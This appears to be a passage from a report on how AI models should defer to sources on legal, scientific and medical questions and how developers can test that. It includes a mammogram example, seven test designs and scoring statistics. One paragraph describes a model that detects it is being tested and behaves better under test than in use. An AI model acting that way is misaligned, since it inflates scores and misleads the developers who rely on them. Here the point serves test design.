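> On a legal question, establish where and when the events happened, asking the user if the answer depends on it. State the rule a court there would have to apply to those events, using the highest-ranking source, and check whether a later statute or decision has changed it. Do not replace a binding rule with another court's view, even if that view is better argued or more common. If the rule is unsettled or likely to change, say so after stating it. Tell the user which place and date the answer assumes, where the rule comes from, and any deadline they could miss. Make clear that arguments for changing the law are not current law.

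The only grounds for departure are those the law itself recognizes, such as a repeal, an overruling or the wrong jurisdiction. The clause includes the phrase "to those events" because the right law is sometimes the newest one and sometimes the one in force when the events happened. The clause specifies what the model should look for, but the model still has to find each legal system's rules on when a new law applies to past events.

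Science has no body whose word settles a question, so the default is a type of evidence:

On a scientific question, a deference policy should tell the model to start from the best recent systematic review or expert assessment and check the main studies for retractions and corrections. The model should depart from that review or assessment if later evidence of similar or better quality contradicts it, or if its main studies share a serious flaw. It should not treat a journal's prestige, a paper's citations or repeated reports of one study as additional evidence. It should tell the user when the evidence was gathered and which people, places or conditions it covers. It should also explain how strong the evidence is, what remains disputed and what would settle the dispute. The space it gives a minority view should depend on the evidence that view adds.

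This clause is the hardest for the model to apply because deciding what counts as "similar or better quality" takes judgment. Where no review exists, the model should describe the few available studies and avoid a firm conclusion. This may not satisfy a user who needs a decision that day, but it is better than inventing a consensus.

### The medical clause and the mammogram question

The woman of 45 with average risk and no symptoms lives in the United States, and she asks whether she should have a mammogram and whether her insurance will pay. The body responsible for preventive care there is the Task Force, whose 2024 recommendation is still current. The panel's new members and the complaints of political editing came later, so they aren't a reason to give this advice less weight. The College disagrees with the Task Force largely about how to weigh benefits against harms, so the clause calls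 for both recommendations. An answer could read:

> The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 (2024). The American College of Physicians recommends routine screening from 50, and advises women in their forties to decide with a doctor (2026). Starting now could find a cancer earlier, but it also means more false alarms and possibly unnecessary treatment. The two groups weigh that benefit and those harms differently. Most US insurers have to cover the scan from 40 at no cost to you. This advice is for women at average risk, so it's worth telling your doctor if a close relative has had breast cancer.

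If she says she just wants to know what to do, the model should ask which would trouble her more, a cancer found late or a false alarm. If she has no preference, it should give her the default, to have the scan, and say that this is the Task Force's advice. A hospital that prefers the College's guideline could change that default, but its chatbot would have to name the College and mention that the Task Force recommends starting at 40.

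The answer would be better with numbers, such as how many women in a thousand have a false alarm over ten years and how many avoid dying of breast cancer. If the two bodies estimate these differently, the model should give the range, because her preferences can't settle the factual part of the dispute.

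## How to test whether a model follows its deference policy

A model can have a clear rule about sources in its prompt and still break it. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave fact-checking models passages whose sources had ratings such as "high trust" or "low trust". Their rule was that the passages should decide the verdict, while the ratings should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. In 14 of 15 comparisons, stating this rule in the prompt increased the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers altered only the ratings. For one model that share rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, and nearly all of the changes were to or from "not enough information". The same prompt had advised models to hold back when every source had a low rating, so they may have followed that advice and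 broken the rule about verdicts.

### Seven tests

The clauses proposed for medicine, law and science suggest seven tests that a developer could run before release.

| Input | Expected result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the source labels on fixed content | A verdict about facts stays the same, but a legal answer follows the court that binds | The factual verdict flips, or the legal answer doesn't |
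| Vary the strength of the evidence and the source's standing separately | The answer moves with the evidence | A famous name makes up for a weak study |
| Repeat a source without adding one | No change | The repeated claim gains ground |
| Change the user's jurisdiction | The answer changes wherever the local rule does | The user gets another place's rule |
| Replace guidance with its successor | The answer follows the version in force on the date in question | The model keeps the old advice or mixes the two |
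| Have a trusted body reverse itself without new evidence | The model reports the reversal and keeps its factual conclusion | The conclusion reverses too, or the answer hides the reversal |
| Ask for the ranking directly, then measure it | Both match the policy | The model describes the policy correctly but doesn't follow it |

Su and colleagues tested the label swap on 1,584 factual claims, and it changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. One claim was that mourners at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis had not practised social distancing. When the researchers raised a Facebook post's rating from low to high, a model switched from "supports" to "refutes", with 95% confidence both times. The new verdict was correct, and trusting the post more could justify the switch. A developer therefore has to decide before testing whether its policy allows such switches.

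In law, the same swap should often change the answer. Suppose the prompt contains conflicting holdings from two appeals courts, and the tester swaps the courts' names. A worker in Atlanta should then get the opposite answer, because the Eleventh Circuit's holding binds the local courts whichever way it ruled. A model that ignored all labels would pass the factual test but fail this one. The tester should invent the statute, because otherwise the model may recall how the Supreme Court settled the matter.

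A tester can separate the effect of evidence from that of a source's standing by pairing every source with every study, as Qi and Lerman did with four of each. They also calculated how often a professor or the WHO moved a model further than a dietitian or a Reddit user did when both cited the same weak study. For Llama 3.3 70B, on the false claim that vaccines cause autism, the professor or the WHO moved the model further in all eight comparisons. This measure counts movement in either direction, so a developer should count only movement towards the source's claim. Other benchmarks cover either the evidence or the source. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) varies the strength of biological evidence and leaves institutional affiliation for future work, while *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses reliability scores for real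 websites.

The closest test of repetition is the experiment in which Schuster and colleagues showed one table twice. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how many other speakers backed a wrong answer. Each speaker was a new source, so it tests conformity. A developer needs both kinds of test item, because independent agreement should influence the model's answer and copies should not. Some of the copies should be paraphrases, such as three articles based on one press release.

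*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle jurisdiction by applying Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China and on a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of questions about a single named jurisdiction correctly. When it had to match three conclusions to three jurisdictions, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

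Those figures warrant caution. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model agreed on its answer. This filter helps explain the near-perfect scores on single jurisdictions. It also makes the low matching scores surprising, since models closely related to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed more than half of the matching items. The answer format may account for some of these failures.

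*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses 731 pairs of cases on which the US and international editions of a clinical reference differ. When they weren't given the guidelines, Gemini models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Some answers mentioned British details such as calling 999 but still applied American criteria, so a grader has to check the recommended treatment rather than the vocabulary.

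The same researchers wrote 630 cases on recently changed guidance. Giving the models the new edition raised their scores by 15 points on average, and giving them the old one lowered every model's score. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that separate outdated answers from other mistakes. One option is the current recommendation, another is the previous one, and the other two are plausible but wrong.

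A test of whether a model prefers a successor to the document it replaced also needs controls, or a model could pass by always preferring the newest document. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built such controls from internet technical standards. For each replaced standard, they wrote an answer that wrongly cites it, one that cites its successor, and one that cites the old standard for a date when it was still in force. A fourth answer cites a different standard that a later document updated but did not replace. Their test is for models that check other models' answers, but a developer could turn the same items into questions.

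Models can recognise that a guideline has changed without fully applying the change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 98.0% of the 1,709 changes but applied only 77.9% in full. Some incomplete answers are not dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small model and judged 61 of the 144 that applied the change incompletely to be clinically wrong.

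Legal benchmarks rarely test how models handle statutes that newer versions have replaced. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviews 53 legal benchmarks and finds that nine record which version of a statute an answer relies on, but none grades models on whether they use the right one. The experiment on Chinese civil judgments by Huang and colleagues does grade this.

No published benchmark appears to cover a trusted body that reverses itself without new evidence, though the CDC provided a real example when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. Because models are trained on so much text about vaccines, a tester should also use an invented agency and an invented food additive. In one version, the agency reverses its safety finding without giving a reason, and in another it cites a large new trial. The model should keep its original conclusion in the first version and change it in the second. If it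 keeps that conclusion in both, it is failing to respond to new evidence.

In the last test, the developer asks the model which of two sources it would trust and compares the reply with the model's measured preferences, as Schuster and colleagues did. A single reply isn't enough, because a model's stated view can change between conversations. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a model ended two conversations by saying that an argument's source should not matter, and ended another by stressing the source's importance.

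### The scores

The label effect is the share of answers the model reverses when the dissenter is labeled an expert, minus the share it reverses when the dissenter is anonymous. Harmful reversals are the share of its right answers that the model gives up, and useful reversals are the share of its errors that it corrects. The break-even rule shows whether the corrections make up for the right answers lost.

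Testing how a model reports disagreement requires two rates. The first is how often the model reports a dispute when the policy requires it to, including each side's position and why they differ. The second is how often it invents or exaggerates a dispute when the evidence is clear. A model that reported a dispute on every question could score perfectly on the first rate but would score terribly on the second. Testing abstention also requires two rates, one for how often the model declines to answer when nothing in the input or its knowledge can settle the question, and one for how often it declines when something can.

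Suppose a developer has a model answer 1,000 questions, then tells it that another assistant disagrees. In one run the developer calls that assistant an expert, and in the other gives it no title.

| | Anonymous: answer reversed | Anonymous: answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: answer reversed | 100 | 60 |
| Expert: answer kept | 20 | 820 |

The model reverses 160 answers for the expert and 120 for the anonymous assistant, a label effect of 4 points. The 920 questions on which both runs had the same outcome don't help to separate the labels. If the label made no difference, the remaining 80 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

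(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

If the label had no effect, the test would give a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance, and a value of 20 or more less than once in 100,000 times. Some versions apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring and gives 19.0 here. The exact version that Tang and Lin use is safer when the counts are small. The 95% margin of error is about ±1.7 points.

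Pairing the questions makes the test much more sensitive. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a statistic of only 6.6. Sensitivity also depends on the number of questions. With 250 questions and the same proportions, the paired statistic would be 5. If the label effect were also only 2 points, with just as many mismatched answers, the statistic would fall to 1.25. This helps explain why Tang and Lin, who had at most 249 questions for each newer model in their test with identical arguments, found a clear effect only when they pooled all four models.

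A significant label effect can lower or raise accuracy. Suppose 45 of the 60 expert-only reversals lost a right answer and 15 corrected an error, while 14 of the 20 anonymous-only reversals lost a right answer and 6 corrected an error. The net loss is 30 right answers from the expert-only reversals and 8 from the anonymous-only ones, so the label lowers accuracy by 22 answers, or 2.2 points. If the 60 expert-only reversals had instead lost 15 right answers and corrected 45 errors, McNemar's statistic would still be 20, but the label would have raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

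### Who decides what is right

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of answer key. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, chatbots matched the endocrinologists' most common answer at most 25% of the time, but they matched the answer closest to the guidelines up to 83% of the time.

A test of a deference policy has an easier standard because answers are graded on whether they follow the policy, so graders don't have to decide which expert is right. For a question about mammograms at 45, the correct answer gives both recommendations and explains the difference. People still have to judge whether a dispute is about facts or values, and whether an agency bypassed its own review. Yang and colleagues had two legally trained reviewers check each item independently, with adjudication when they disagreed. A developer could do the same with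 specialists from both sides of a dispute.

If the specialists can't agree on an item, it is still useful for measuring the label effect, because that measurement doesn't need an answer key. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) doesn't use an answer key either. It compares the mental health treatments that 41 models offered freely with the same models' ratings of those treatments, and finds that the models mostly recommended treatments they rated well.

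Answer keys also go out of date. *NitiBench+* describes a benchmark in which 2.3% of the legal citations were outdated after two years. Every item should therefore have a scheduled review date.

### Graders with the same preferences

Open answers take too long for people to grade in bulk, so developers use models to grade them. A grader that favours government agencies may give higher marks to answers that also favour them, and the test would then miss the fault it is meant to find. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a Gemini model to grade Gemini models. The grader's marks matched physicians' on 89% of 200 answers, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions on those answers, so agreement on new ones may be lower. Zeng and colleagues got almost the same result from two graders, but OpenAI made both, so they may share the same biases.

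Model graders can also trust a faulty answer key over the text. When Shah and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the documents, it caught 23 of 24 citations to replaced standards. When they added an official-looking record that wrongly listed those standards as in force, it caught one. When they warned the model that the record was incomplete, it again caught most of them, but the false alarms also returned.

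Graders may also be poor at recognising real disputes. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models acting as judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, which could be "conflicting". GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side on 27 claims where the correct verdict was "conflicting", even though it had listed evidence for the other side on 18 of them.

Replacing the sources' names with codes such as "Body A" before grading removes much of the risk. The grader can still check whether an answer reports both positions, and simple software can check whether the original answer named the right bodies. The developer should also use graders from more than one company and test them on a mix of answers with known errors and answers verified as correct. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends using such a mix to test AI evaluators in science. The verified answers are needed to identify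 a grader that objects to everything, because it would also catch every known error.

### From multiple choice to long answers with search

A model that must pick A or B can't report a disagreement, so forced choice shows which answer the model prefers but not whether it follows the policy. Long answers are harder to score. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* describes an answer that supported counselling on breastfeeding, as the Preventive Services Task Force does, but also told the patient that the decision depended on her goals and her doctor's advice. A grader limited to "match" or "no match" called it a match. The study also classed it as equivocating, which is more informative.

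Citing the right source is a separate skill from finding the right recommendation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested eight models on conversations based on 3,418 guidelines. GPT-5 identified the relevant recommendation 79% of the time but named the right guideline only 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if a policy requires a model to tell users whose guidance it follows, the test should score citations separately. The benchmark tests one recommendation at a time, so it doesn't cover conflicts between guidelines.

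Search also makes testing harder because the model influences which sources it sees. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) used pairs of results from AI agents' own searches that met the user's request equally well, and removed the websites' names from the text. It tested each result with each web address in both positions, without running a new search. This keeps the content realistic and the comparison fair, but doesn't test how the model chooses search terms or when it stops searching. A developer could test those steps by running full searches on saved copies of the web that differ only in their source labels.

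A model may also detect that it is being tested, since patients don't usually send pairs of tables and ask for a single letter. If it follows the policy more closely in tests than elsewhere, its scores will be too high. To check for this, the developer can rewrite a sample of items as ordinary messages and compare the results. The developer can also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, though a model could detect a test without mentioning it.

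### Publishing the results

Tang and Lin propose an audit card that records the model, date, test conditions, number of questions, initial accuracy and scores. A system card, the report that many developers publish with a new model, could include one audit card for each of the seven tests. The audit card should give the number of questions even when the model makes no mistakes, because with no failures in 300 independent questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

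Test results should be dated, because developers change and withdraw models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) followed up an audit of four models and found that their providers had retired two and scheduled a third for shutdown, while the fourth was no longer available through the service the auditors had used. Developers should rerun the tests whenever they change the model, the system prompt or the search software, and operators should rerun them when they change their source list.
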